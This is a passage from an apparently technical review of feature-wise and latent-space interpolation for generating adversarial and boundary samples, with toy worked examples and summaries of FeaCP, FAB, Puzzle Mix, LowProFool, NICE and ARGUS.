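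min(aᵢ, b₁ᵢ, …, bₖᵢ) ≤ xᵢ ≤ max(aᵢ, b₁ᵢ, …, bₖᵢ) for every feature i.

Straight-line blending of the same samples uses one coefficient per sample for all features, and the blends fill the samples' convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them. Feature-wise blending can also use equal coefficients across features, so the box it fills always contains the hull. Guide weights do not enlarge the box as long as the combined weights still add up to 1 in each feature.

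The box can be much larger than the hull because it can have many more dimensions. A source and four guides have a hull of at most four dimensions, however many features they have. Their box has one dimension for every feature in which the samples differ, up to 3,072 for CIFAR-10. In the toy space, adding a second guide at (0.9, 0.1, 0.5), which the classifier puts in B with a score of 1.5, makes the hull a flat triangle and the box a solid measuring 0.7 by 0.7 by 0.6.

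Li and colleagues describe feature-wise blending as "limiting the search space" to an "adaptive neighborhood". Two MNIST digits both have black corners, so the box of possible blends between them has no width there, and the search cannot add grey specks as an attack in a small ball can. But where the samples differ, the box is much wider than the usual ball. A budget of 8/255 lets each colour value vary over about 6% of its range. If pixel values were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the box between two random pictures would cover a third of each pixel's range on average, and the box around a source and four guides would cover two-thirds.

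*Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples* gives some support for searching this widely. It argues that small balls and low-dimensional subspaces give too limited a view, and that information from more directions and greater distances should better characterise how adversarial examples relate to the network. A segment reaches far in one direction, and a small ball covers every direction but only at short range. The box reaches far in many directions, though not all.

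With one guide, each feature can move only towards the guide's value, never away from it. The box therefore excludes most of the small ball around the source and may also exclude the nearest part of the boundary. Using more guides reduces this problem. Suppose a pixel's values in the source and the guides are independent draws from the same distribution, with no ties. With four guides, the source has a 40% chance of having the lowest or highest value, so about 60% of features can move both ways. With twenty guides, about 90% can. This may be a reason to require several guides, although the claims don't include a reason for choosing four.

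### A shorter way to the boundary

In the toy classifier, the score of a feature-wise blend of a and b is

s = −1.2 + 2.4t₁ + 0.6t₂,

so the blend is on the boundary whenever 4t₁ + t₂ = 2. Many sets of weights satisfy this. The table compares the straight line with three of them, each the best by a different measure.

| Blend | Weights | Boundary sample | L2 change | L-infinity change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
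| Straight line | (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) | (0.44, 0.44, 0.44) | 0.416 | 0.24 |
| Shortest in L2 | (0.471, 0.118, 0) | (0.482, 0.271, 0.2) | 0.291 | 0.282 |
| Shortest in L-infinity, third feature fixed | (0.4, 0.4, 0) | (0.44, 0.44, 0.2) | 0.339 | 0.24 |
| Fewest features changed | (0.5, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.300 | 0.30 |

The smallest L2 change that crosses the boundary is 30% smaller than the change along the straight line. Its weights are in the ratio 4:1:0, the same as the classifier's coefficients for the three features. Feature-wise weights can therefore reflect importance, because a blend crosses the boundary with the least movement when it moves each feature in proportion to its effect on the score.

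Separate weights don't help in L-infinity, because the straight line already moves both useful features equally far. It also moves the third feature, but that doesn't increase the L-infinity distance. The shortest change in L2 has an L-infinity distance of 0.282, compared with 0.24 for the straight line.

The tie in L-infinity depends on the guide, however. The toy samples differ by 0.6 in every feature, but real pictures differ much more in some features than in others. For example, a guide at (0.5, 0.8, 0.8) has a score of 0.6 and belongs to B. The straight line to it crosses the boundary at t = 2/3, where the second and third features have each moved by 0.4. Interpolating with weights of (0.8, 0.4, 0) reaches the boundary without moving any feature more than 0.24. The shortest L2 change is again 0.291, compared with 0.6 for the straight line.

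Feature-wise blending makes better use of a small perturbation budget. A single weight has to be small enough to keep the feature in which the samples differ most within the budget, so even a fairly close CIFAR-10 guide could make up only about 6% of a straight-line blend. At that weight, a pixel that differs by 0.05 moves by only 0.003. With its own weight, the pixel can move by the full budget of 0.031. More blends that cross the boundary may therefore fit within the budget, although a guide in the wrong direction will still not help.

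*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) introduces FAB, which finds short changes without a guide. FAB approximates the boundary near its current point as a flat surface, then finds the points on that surface closest to the current point and to the original input. It measures distance in L1 (the sum of the changes to all features), L2 or L-infinity. It takes a weighted average of the two results to avoid drifting away from the original, and a small extra step to help cross the boundary. The toy boundary is already flat, so a single projection from the source gives the exact distances: 0.3 in L1, 0.291 in L2 and 0.24 in L-infinity.

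Feature-wise blending cannot improve on these distances, because its box is only part of the space FAB can search. Blending matches them here because both guides have higher values than the source in the two features that raise the score. A guide at (0.8, 0.1, 0.8) also belongs to B, with a score of 1.1, but moving the second feature towards it lowers the score. The best weight for that feature is therefore 0, and the shortest change within the box increases to 0.3.

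So the benefit of a guide must be something other than distance. Guided samples might look more natural, or people might learn more about the classifier from them, but the size of the box makes both uncertain.

### What the larger search space costs in realism

A blend with a single weight looks like a double exposure, in which both pictures show through everywhere and keep their shapes. Separate weights may not preserve these shapes, because one pixel can come from the source and its neighbour from the guide. The claims of the patent application do not require neighbouring pixels to have similar weights, so some corners of the box are random pixel-by-pixel patchworks of the two photographs.

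The box may exclude very little. If one picture is all black and the other all white, the straight line between them contains only plain greys, while the box contains every possible picture. Real pairs are never this far apart, but a dark photograph and a bright one with the same layout produce a larger box than two similar photographs do. A large box may also contain real samples of third classes, or even of the source's class.

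Networks can give confident answers to such pictures. The review *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) describes "fooling examples", images that people cannot recognise but a network classifies with high confidence. *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (2025) describes images that look like noise but from which a chosen network can extract hidden information, and suggests that they could pass as authorised users in a face recognition system. The paper contrasts them with existing adversarial examples, which lie close to a real data point. A search that maximises loss over a wide box could end at a similar image, where a confident wrong answer would reveal little about how the network treats real pictures.

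Leaving the convex hull of the training images is not a sign that a blend has become unrealistic, because real images usually lie outside it too. *Decision boundaries and convex hulls in the feature space* (2022) reports that every test image it examined lay outside the convex hull of the training set, and that earlier work had found the same for many image datasets, both in pixels and in the features that networks compute. A straight-line blend of training images always lies inside their hull in pixel space, so in this respect it is less like a new photograph than many points outside the hull are. The paper proposes treating an image as suspicious if it lies in or near the training hull in the network's feature space and is also close to a decision boundary there. However, leaving the hull does not make a blend more realistic either, since most of the space outside it consists of static.

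How much this matters depends on the purpose. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* accepts that a mixture of two pictures may look meaningless to people, but cites evidence that training on such mixtures can improve both ordinary accuracy and robustness. It argues that training on adversarial examples works because the open space near the boundary is limited enough for a model to learn. That explanation fits samples close to the boundary, but it becomes weaker as the box grows.

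The box also depends on the choice of features, unlike a convex hull, which contains the same pictures whichever axes describe them. If the toy classifier's inputs were rotated so that one axis ran along the diagonal from a to b, the two samples would differ only in that feature. The box would shrink to the segment between them, and feature-wise blending would give the same samples as straight-line blending. For pictures, giving separate weights to pixels, to wavelet coefficients or to the features inside a network would produce three different search spaces.

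### Maximising the loss can run past the boundary

The weights (0.471, 0.118, 0) come from minimising the distance to the boundary. The method in the patent application maximises the loss instead, which can give very different weights.

Suppose the search starts at the source, with all three toy weights at 0, and follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. The gradient points along (4, 1, 0), so the first weight grows four times as fast as the second and the third stays at 0. The blend reaches the boundary at exactly the closest point, but the search continues past it because the loss is still rising.

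| Point on the path | Weights | Score | Loss | L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | (0, 0, 0) | −1.2 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Boundary | (0.471, 0.118, 0) | 0 | 0.69 | 0.291 |
| First feature reaches the guide's value | (1, 0.25, 0) | 1.35 | 1.58 | 0.618 |
| Highest loss in the box | (1, 1, 0) | 1.8 | 1.95 | 0.849 |

The loss is the usual cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class, A. At the end of the path, the blend has the guide's values in both features that affect the score. The third weight doesn't affect the loss, so it stays where it started. If it had started at 1, the search would have returned the guide itself, which is a correctly classified sample of B.

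The final weights show which features raise the score when they move towards the guide, but they don't preserve the features' relative importance. The first feature has four times the effect of the second, yet both have the same weight.

This problem is general because the guide is itself a point in the box, so the highest loss in the box is at least as high as the loss at the guide. The confidence threshold makes the problem worse by selecting guides that the network confidently assigns to other classes, where the loss for the source's label is high. The point with the highest loss may even score higher than the guide. With the guide at (0.8, 0.1, 0.8), for example, the search keeps the source's higher value in the second feature and reaches a score of 1.2, compared with 1.1 for the guide.

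The published objective seems to do little to keep the blend near the decision boundary. In the patent claims, Li and colleagues list its terms as the classification loss, the guide weights and the balance coefficient. They list no distance from the source, and the search has no rule for stopping when the prediction changes. The box constraint keeps the blend among its samples but allows it to reach a guide, even with normalised coefficients, because one guide can have a coefficient of 1 and everything else 0. The limit on the number of rounds may end the search early, but the same limit could stop one source short of the boundary and take another far past it.

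Normalising after each update can unintentionally limit how far the blend moves toward the guide. Suppose the search starts with equal coefficients for the toy source and guide, takes plain gradient steps of size 0.1 on the score, cuts any coefficient above 1 back to 1, and then divides by the sum. Pixel values are positive, so each useful step raises the source's coefficient as well as the guide's, and the division cancels part of the progress. The guide's share settles at about 0.75 in the first feature and 0.8 in the second. The blend then scores about 1.09, short of the guide's score but well past the boundary.

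This is hard to reconcile with the stated aims of FeaCP. Li and colleagues want samples with "strong attack ability" that are also in the "ambiguous region" around the boundary. These aims conflict near the boundary. With two classes, the loss there is always 0.69, so an attack that is stronger as measured by loss has to move the sample away from the boundary.

A rule from *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) could control the overshoot. The paper saves the intermediate sample as soon as an attack changes the prediction, and trains on it in place of the unaltered sample. If the toy search took small steps, the same rule would stop it just past the closest point. A search that starts at the source could use the rule without changing the box or the loss.

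Another option is to let the search finish and then bisect the line back to the source. From the end point (0.8, 0.8, 0.2), this gives the boundary sample (0.44, 0.44, 0.2), at an L2 distance of 0.339. That is closer than the straight-line blend at 0.416 but farther than 0.291, because the search has lost the 4:1 ratio by the time it finishes, and bisection cannot recover the weights it had when it first crossed the boundary.

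A penalty on distance would keep the ratio, but it requires choosing a strength. If the toy search maximised the score minus μ/2 times the squared L2 change, it would move the source by (4, 1, 0)/μ. The source would land on the boundary when μ is about 14.2, fall short at higher values and overshoot at lower ones. The right strength depends on the source's distance from the boundary, so one setting cannot suit every source.

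Some overshoot can be useful. *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples* introduces OptMargin, an attack that looks for adversarial examples that remain adversarial under small further changes. Such examples must lie some distance past the boundary. The attacker should choose that distance deliberately rather than let it depend on the guide's position.

### Are guided samples easier to interpret?

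Li and colleagues call FeaCP's samples "more explainable" than those of attacks without guides. In one sense this is true by construction, because each sample has a known source and known guides, and each of its features lies between values found in real pictures. Someone examining the sample can compare it with the guides to see where a change might have come from. An ordinary attack provides only the source and a pattern of changes.

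However, a picture may not make sense even when its guides are known. The box can contain static, so a blend can have every pixel between two real values and still show nothing recognisable. Unguided samples are also not all meaningless "blind spots", since the ordinary attack examples that Crawford and colleagues studied mostly exploited features that do help to predict the class. Guided and unguided samples therefore differ less sharply than the FeaCP abstract suggests, and the abstract mentions no test of whether people understand guided samples better.

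For the toy pair, the weights can also serve as an explanation, with a high weight marking an important feature, but only because a and b differ equally in every feature. With the guide at (0.5, 0.8, 0.8), the differences are unequal, and the shortest L2 change has weights of about (0.941, 0.118, 0), a ratio of 8:1. A search that follows the gradient of the loss from the source and stops at the boundary gives weights of (0.8, 0.4, 0), a ratio of 2:1. The classifier's coefficients are 4:1 in both cases. In general, the weight for the shortest change is proportional to the feature's coefficient divided by the difference between the samples in that feature, so a feature in which they barely differ can have a high weight without being important.

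A low weight can be misleading too. With the guide at (0.8, 0.1, 0.8), the second feature has a weight of 0, although it affects the score as much as before. The weight shows only that moving that feature toward this guide doesn't help.

With several guides, the weights are not unique. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.2 in the source, 0.4 in one guide and 0.8 in another, and the blend has 0.4. That value could come entirely from the first guide, or two-thirds from the source and one-third from the second guide. The picture, the prediction and the loss are the same either way, so the loss alone cannot determine which guide "explains" the pixel. The starting point and the guide weights may determine which explanation the search returns, but they are details of the search and don't describe the classifier.

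Multiplying a feature's change by its coefficient gives a better measure because the result is the feature's contribution to the score. For the closest boundary sample in the toy example, the first feature contributes 1.13 of the 1.2 needed and the second contributes 0.07, a ratio of 16:1. A neural network has no fixed coefficients, but we can do a similar check by setting one group of features back to the source's values and measuring how much the scores change. If resetting the features with the highest weights barely changes the scores, the weights are a poor explanation.

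The weights could also be compared with a local explanation, a simple model that approximates the classifier around one input. Its coefficients or rules show what drove the prediction. *ABLE* (2025) constructs such models from pairs of adversarial examples, so samples near the boundary can contribute to an explanation even if nobody can interpret them individually. Because the model is fitted to many samples, the explanation depends less on the choice of one guide than a single set of interpolation weights does.

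## Taking the weights from measured feature importance

FeaCP searches for interpolation weights. An alternative is to measure how much each feature contributes to the prediction and use that to decide how much of it to replace. Moving the most important features reaches the boundary with a small change, but someone falsifying a loan application may prefer to alter less important details that the bank seldom checks.

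### Saliency and integrated gradients

The simplest measure is gradient saliency, the size of the derivative of the model's score or loss with respect to each feature. In the toy classifier it is 4, 1 and 0 for the three features at every point. In a neural network it varies from point to point and can be misleading. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-feature network whose output rises with x until x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the feature appears irrelevant, yet lowering x to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. Something similar can happen at a source sample that a network classifies with near certainty, because the output there is almost flat.

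Their alternative, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line between two inputs. With the source a at one end and the guide b at the other, the contribution of feature i to an output F is

IGᵢ = (bᵢ − aᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(a + t(b − a))/∂xᵢ dt.

The integral is the average slope along the line, which a computer approximates using 20 to 300 gradient evaluations. The contributions add up to F(b) − F(a), a property called completeness. In the one-feature example, the slope is 1 for half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 for the rest, so the feature's contribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the full change in the output.

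Sundararajan and colleagues recommend starting the line at a neutral input, such as a black image. The result then shows how the source differs from black, which may have little to do with the guide. But the definition works for any two inputs, and *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) states it for any curve between them. For the toy pair, the contributions from source to guide are 2.4, 0.6 and 0, which add up to the score's rise from −1.2 to 1.8.

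One way to turn these numbers into weights is to make each weight proportional to its feature's importance, then increase all the weights together until the blend reaches the boundary. The table shows the result for the toy source and the guide at (0.5, 0.8, 0.8), which differs from the source by 0.3 in the first feature and 0.6 in each of the other two.

| Weights proportional to | Weights at the boundary | L2 change |
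|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one weight for all) | (0.667, 0.667, 0.667) | 0.600 |
| Integrated gradients | (0.8, 0.4, 0) | 0.339 |
| Gradient | (0.889, 0.222, 0) | 0.298 |
| Gradient divided by the difference | (0.941, 0.118, 0) | 0.291 |

Every measure of importance works better than a single weight, mainly because it leaves the useless third feature unchanged. Integrated gradients give the longest path of the three measures because they already include the difference between the samples, and blending multiplies by that difference again. A good measure of importance therefore doesn't necessarily give good weights.

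### Mixing pictures by saliency

Most work that uses saliency to combine two pictures has a different goal. It produces extra training data, and it uses saliency to keep the recognisable part of each picture visible. Kim, Choo and Song (2020), in *Puzzle Mix*, combine a source and a guide as

x = (1 − z) ⊙ Πₐa + z ⊙ Π_b b.

Here z is a mask that holds the guide's share of each region, and Πₐ and Π_b rearrange the regions of each picture before mixing. The saliency of a pixel is the L2 norm of the loss gradient over its colour channels. The method averages saliency within each region of a coarse grid, from 2 by 2 to 16 by 16 regions, and scales these averages to add up to 1 for each picture.

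It then chooses the mask by minimising the saliency that the mixture hides. If a region holds 0.08 of the source's saliency and 0.03 of the guide's, showing the source there hides 0.03, showing the guide hides 0.08, and an even blend hides half of each, or 0.055. If this were the only term, an intermediate weight would never hide less than the better all-or-nothing choice. Kim and colleagues also penalise abrupt changes between neighbouring regions, in both the mask and the picture, and add a term that keeps the guide's overall share near a randomly drawn ratio. These additions can make an even blend the best choice, and the mask may take the values 0, ½ and 1.

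A second step keeps the mask fixed and moves regions within each picture so that more of the salient ones are visible. For example, if a cat's face and a dog's face are in the same place, it can shift one of them. A penalty on distance discourages large moves. The method runs each step once because further rounds changed almost nothing.

On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, Puzzle Mix cut the error of a wide residual network on unaltered images from 21.14% to 15.95%. Allowing only 0 and 1 in the mask raised the error to 17.39%, and leaving out the rearrangement raised it to 16.38%.

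The robustness results are much weaker. Kim and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single gradient-sign step of the full budget. With a budget of 8/255, the error was 63.71% with Puzzle Mix, 63.92% with plain training and 56.60% with ordinary mixup. On a smaller network, Puzzle Mix lowered the error from 88.89% to 79.47%, but mixup lowered it further, to 70.09%.

A variant that also adds adversarial changes to about a tenth of the images reduced the wide network's FGSM error to 47.18%, but its error under seven-step PGD was 90.18%. Another version of the training lowered the FGSM error further, to 43.16%, but raised the PGD error to 91.19%. Resistance to the single-step attack is therefore weak evidence of resistance to a stronger one.

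*SaliencyMix* (Uddin, Monira and colleagues, 2020) uses a simpler procedure. It finds the most salient pixel of one picture, cuts out a rectangle of random size around it, and pastes it at the same position in another picture. The new label mixes the two original labels in proportion to the area each picture fills. A separate algorithm computes the saliency map by estimating what would catch a person's eye, so the map doesn't show which pixels the classifier uses. Patches from the least salient area gave clearly higher classification errors, presumably because the label then includes an object that isn't in the picture.

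The natural comparison is CutMix, an earlier method that pastes a rectangle from a random position. On ImageNet pictures altered with FGSM, accuracy was 8.2% with ordinary training, 31.0% with CutMix and 32.96% with SaliencyMix. Nearly all the improvement therefore comes from pasting patches, and using saliency adds about two percentage points. Uddin and colleagues report no results for attacks stronger than FGSM. In tests by Kim and colleagues, CutMix made the wide CIFAR-100 network more vulnerable to FGSM, with an error of 79.34%, so even the benefit of pasting depends on the setting.

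Both methods draw the mixing ratio at random and never check where the prediction changes, so they do not target the decision boundary. Kim and colleagues consider it a success that an ordinary classifier often ranks a mixture's two original classes first and second. Some of these mixtures may be close to a tie between the two classes, but the method does not search for them.

### Different steps for different brain regions

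*Adaptive Adversarial Data Augmentation with Trajectory Constraint for Alzheimer's Disease Conversion Prediction* (Cho, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that moves samples between diagnostic groups and learns how far to change each feature. The aim is to predict which people with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's disease within three years. Those who do ("progressive" cases) are much rarer in the data than those who remain stable, so the method creates additional progressive cases.

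Each sample consists of measurements from 148 brain regions, and each person has a first scan and a follow-up. The method alters a progressive patient's first scan X by repeating

X ← X + |E| ⊙ sign(∇ₓ L(f(X, age), stable)),

where L is the classifier's loss for the label "stable" and E holds a separate step size for every region. Each step makes the scan look less like a stable case and so, Cho and colleagues argue, more like Alzheimer's disease. A similar rule, with its own step sizes, moves the follow-up scan back towards the stable group. The number of steps in each direction is half the number of months between the scans, so patients with longer intervals undergo larger changes.

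A penalty on the L2 distance between the altered first scan and the altered follow-up keeps the changes realistic by encouraging the two paths to meet somewhere between the real scans. The follow-up acts rather like a guide sample from the same person. Training minimises the classification loss plus α times this penalty, adjusting the classifier and the step sizes together.

The data came from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative. One dataset had measurements of amyloid, a protein that builds up in the disease, for 631 stable and 98 progressive cases. The other had measurements of the brain's uptake of FDG, a sugar tracer, for 1,827 stable and 459 progressive cases. Cho and colleagues compared their method with six others: mixup, SMOTE (which interpolates between samples of the rare class), a method based on uncertainty in the classifier's scores, and three generative models. The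 table shows their results for a simple neural network. F1 combines precision, the share of positive predictions that are right, with recall, the share of positive cases found.

| Training data | Amyloid accuracy | Amyloid F1 | FDG accuracy | FDG F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added samples | 80.59% | 54.11% | 81.22% | 65.97% |
| Mixup | 82.65% | 55.43% | 83.12% | 67.35% |
| SMOTE | 83.56% | 56.78% | 83.77% | 67.10% |
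| Cho and colleagues | 87.67% | 61.27% | 85.01% | 68.21% |

The method also did best with two other classifiers, though sometimes narrowly. With one of them, it had an F1 score of 61.98% on the amyloid data, compared with 61.57% for the best generative model. Such margins are small for a test set of about 146 people, roughly 20 of them progressive cases. Accuracy is also a poor guide here, because a classifier that always predicted "stable" would be about 86.6% accurate on the amyloid data.

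Without the constraint (α = 0), the simple network's amyloid accuracy was 81.74% and its F1 score was 56.05%, both below SMOTE's, so most of the advantage depends on the constraint. Cho and colleagues did not test a version with one step size for all regions, so the benefit of region-specific steps is unknown. The learned steps varied widely, with a standard deviation nearly as large as their mean.

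A reviewer objected that the classifier starts out untrained, so its early gradients are unreliable. Cho and colleagues agreed that this can make early updates unstable but said that gradually lowering the learning rate had led to reliable convergence. They also accepted that the disease may not progress at a steady rate, but they could not model a more complicated course with only two scans per person.

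This method isn't designed to reach the boundary either. If the classifier already correctly labels a first scan as progressive, moving the scan away from "stable" takes it farther from the boundary.

### Tabular data

Blending is harder for tables of personal or financial records. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a loan application, where income is a number with a skewed distribution and marital status is a category. Blending two pixel values gives another pixel value, but no marital status lies 40% of the way from single to married. Features can also depend on each other, and a change of one unit may be trivial in one column and large in another. *TabAttackBench* therefore measures the distance of a change, counts the altered features, checks whether the record has become an outlier, and compares each change with that feature's usual spread.

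LowProFool, from Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, uses importance to decide what to leave alone. For a record x, a change r and a desired class c, it minimises

L(x + r, c) + λ‖v ⊙ r‖₂.

The first term is the loss for the desired class, and the second penalizes changes to important features. The importance vector v contains the absolute correlation of each feature with the label. It represents what an expert would inspect, which may differ from what the classifier uses. If all the toy training samples lay on the diagonal through a and b, the three features would have the same correlation with the class, although the classifier ignores the third. After each step, the method clips every feature to the range found in the data. It returns the result with the smallest weighted change among those that change the prediction.

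Ballet and colleagues tested LowProFool on four credit datasets against DeepFool, an attack that searches for the shortest path to the boundary. LowProFool changed the prediction for 86% to 97% of records, and DeepFool did so for nearly all of them. On the German Credit data, LowProFool's average change was larger than DeepFool's in plain L2 distance (0.344 against 0.210) but about half as large when weighted by feature importance (0.039 against 0.076).

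LowProFool minimises the weighted distance, so a good result on that measure is unsurprising. It did less well on other measures. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) compared it with DeepFool and another attack without a fixed budget, and found that LowProFool's changes were the easiest to notice of the three. Ballet and colleagues also dropped unordered categories and treated other discrete features as continuous, which avoids much of the difficulty of tabular data.

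He and colleagues describe the opposite strategy, the Feature Importance Guided Attack, which alters the most influential features so that it needs to change only a few.

Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2021), in *NICE*, avoid intermediate values altogether. Their method produces counterfactual explanations by copying whole values from a guide, so every interpolation weight is either 0 or 1:

1. Find the nearest correctly classified training sample of the other class. A differing category adds 1 to the distance, and a differing number adds the difference divided by that feature's range.
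2. For each feature in which the two samples still differ, try copying the guide's value into the source.
3. Keep the copy with the highest reward. The reward can be the change in score, the change in score per unit of distance, or one that also favours realistic records.
4. Repeat until the prediction changes.

In the toy example, copying the first feature from b raises the score from −1.2 to 1.2, while copying the second raises it only to −0.6 and copying the third leaves it unchanged. The method keeps only the first change and stops at (0.8, 0.2, 0.2), which is well past the boundary. Bisecting back toward the source would bring the point closer to the boundary, but categorical features may have no intermediate values to try.

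The search always succeeds, because copying every feature produces the guide. It needs no gradients, so it works on decision trees. On 40 datasets, it found a counterfactual for every record, while five of the six competing methods failed on at least a fifth of the records. The sixth returns a nearby sample of the other class.

Copying real values doesn't guarantee a realistic record. Taking "20 years in current job" from an older guide makes no sense for a 25-year-old applicant. Brughmans and colleagues also checked whether counterfactuals made for a neural network would change the prediction of a random forest trained on the same data. The unmodified guides changed it in 94.3% of cases, but the blends that altered as few features as possible did so in only 68.3%. Blends that alter fewer features therefore seem to depend more on the particular model.

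### How far to trust the scores

An importance score depends on the model, so weights measured before adversarial training may be out of date by the end of it. In *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020) found that adversarial training concentrates the contributions on fewer features, both in image networks and in simple models of tabular data. This held for integrated gradients and for a method based on Shapley values. Chalasani and colleagues also note that ordinary training often produces explanations that change markedly between nearly identical inputs, so two similar sources could receive very different weights.

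The scores also depend on the method. Shapley values switch features from one input's values to the other's, one at a time, and average each feature's effect over every possible order. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them with integrated gradients on a function that returns the smaller of two features, as the input goes from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated gradients give the first feature all the credit for the rise from 0 to 1, while Shapley values give each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective, though they argue that integrated gradients are the only method of their type to satisfy certain reasonable conditions. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that others have since found counterexamples to this claim, and prove uniqueness under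 different sets of conditions.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more damaging result: for fairly flexible models, including neural networks, any attribution method that is complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. A method is linear if its attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of the two models' attributions. Integrated gradients and the Shapley-based method SHAP are both complete and linear. The theorem shows that such failures are possible, but not how common they are in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then evaluating the model repeatedly, which can work better than a complicated attribution method. NICE does something close to this when it tries each copy and checks the new score.

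Trying the copies also avoids a problem with saliency measured only at the source. In the toy example, the gradient ranks the second feature above the third even for the guide at (0.8, 0.1, 0.8), although the second feature should not move towards that guide at all. Integrated gradients from source to guide show the problem by giving the second feature a contribution of −0.1. Saliency that keeps only the size of the gradient cannot show it, because the sign of the contribution depends on where the guide is.

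A simple way to test whether the importance scores help is to shuffle the weights among the features, rescale them so that the L2 change has the same length, and compare how often the original and shuffled weights change the prediction. For the original toy pair, shuffling the weights of the shortest L2 change, (0.471, 0.118, 0), gives five other orders, which cover the same distance but end between 0.07 and 1.13 short of a zero score. If shuffled weights changed the prediction about as often on a real network, the importance scores would be adding nothing.

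For pictures, the random masks should be as smooth as the ones they replace, since a patch and a scatter of single pixels can affect a network very differently. Comparing SaliencyMix with CutMix comes close to such a test for training, because both paste rectangles and differ mainly in how they choose the position. On unaltered ImageNet pictures, the error was 21.26% with SaliencyMix and 21.40% with CutMix.

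## Interpolating in a learned representation instead of the raw input

Better weights change how much of each picture shows at each point, but a pixel blend still can't move anything. Suppose the source is a row of nine black pixels with a white dot at position 3, and the guide has its dot at position 7. Averaging the two gives grey dots at positions 3 and 7. If a code stored just the position of the dot, the two codes would be 3 and 7, with 5 halfway between. Drawing a picture from that code gives one white dot at position 5, which looks as real as either original.

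Latent interpolation does the same with a code that a network has learned. An encoder E turns each picture into a latent representation, and a decoder D turns the blended code back into a picture:

x = D((1 − t)E(a) + tE(b)).

A learned code may hold hundreds of numbers, few as easy to interpret as a position. But if the numbers represent properties such as shape, pose and colour, decoding a blend of two codes can produce a single object with intermediate features.

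### What decoding costs

Even at t = 0, with no guide in the blend, the decoder rarely reproduces the source image exactly, and the classifier may get the reconstruction wrong for that reason alone. A perturbation budget of 8/255 leaves little room for reconstruction error, because an error of 9/255 in a single colour value exceeds it.

Someone also has to train the encoder and decoder, on data similar to the classifier's.

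The third drawback is imprecision. If the code comes from a layer of the classifier, the remaining layers can classify it directly, so a code on the decision boundary is easy to find. But the network may give the decoded picture a different label from the code, as Zhou, Tsang and Yin (2019) point out in *Latent Adversarial Defence with Boundary-guided Generation*. A code on the boundary can therefore produce a picture well away from the boundary.

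The remedy is to decode at every step of the bisection and classify the decoded image. These images form a curved path through pixel space, which must still cross the boundary if the decoder is continuous and the classifier puts the two *reconstructions*, not just the original samples, in different classes.

### ARGUS: testing networks with blended codes

Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2025), in *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation*, use blended codes to look for faults in image classifiers. Their method, ARGUS, works as follows:

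1. Train a VQ-VAE (vector-quantised variational autoencoder) to rebuild the training images. Its encoder produces code vectors, a quantiser replaces each one with the nearest entry in a learned list called the codebook, and the decoder draws the picture from those entries. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus two terms that pull code vectors and codebook entries together.
2. Continue training with two discriminators, networks that learn to tell originals from blends. One compares codes and the other compares pictures. The VQ-VAE learns to fool both while still rebuilding images well.
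3. Set the discriminators aside. Encode a source and a guide from another class, blend the codes with a fixed weight t, quantise the result and decode it.
4. Give the picture to the classifier under test and count an error if the prediction is wrong.

Duan and colleagues set t to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 and use the same value in training and generation. ARGUS never searches for the boundary, and it doesn't use the classifier until the last step. The same images can therefore test later versions of a classifier, as long as the underlying data stay the same.

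The quantiser makes the pictures change in jumps. Suppose a code vector is a single number and the codebook contains 0 and 1. If the source's code is 0.1 and the guide's is 0.9, a blend with t = 0.3 gives 0.34, which the quantiser rounds to 0, the source's own entry. If the codes are 0.4 and 1.2, the same weight gives 0.64, which rounds to 1, so this part of the code switches to the guide's entry. A small t therefore replaces some parts of a picture's code and leaves others unchanged. Bisection could find the jump at which the prediction changes, but there may be no picture at which the two classes tie.

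Duan and colleagues tested six networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and 50 classes of ImageNet. They chose ten originals from each dataset and blended each with about 30,000 guides. The table shows the results for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, alongside those for ADAPT, a competing method that uses the network's neuron activity to steer its changes. SSIM measures structural similarity to the original, and 1 means identical.

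| Method | SSIM | Different wrong labels per original | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGUS, t = 0.1 | 0.915 | 4.4 | 29.40% |
| ARGUS, t = 0.2 | 0.822 | 6.1 | 39.96% |
| ARGUS, t = 0.3 | 0.660 | 8.9 | 48.02% |
| ADAPT | 0.554 | 8.2 | 38.93% |

With a larger weight t, ARGUS finds more errors of more kinds but moves the pictures further from their originals. At t = 0.3, an original led to nearly all nine possible wrong labels. At t = 0.1, ARGUS found fewer errors than ADAPT on both CIFAR-10 networks. Its advantage over ADAPT was largest on ImageNet, where its error rate for a ResNet50 was 62.84% at t = 0.3, compared with 18.03% for ADAPT.

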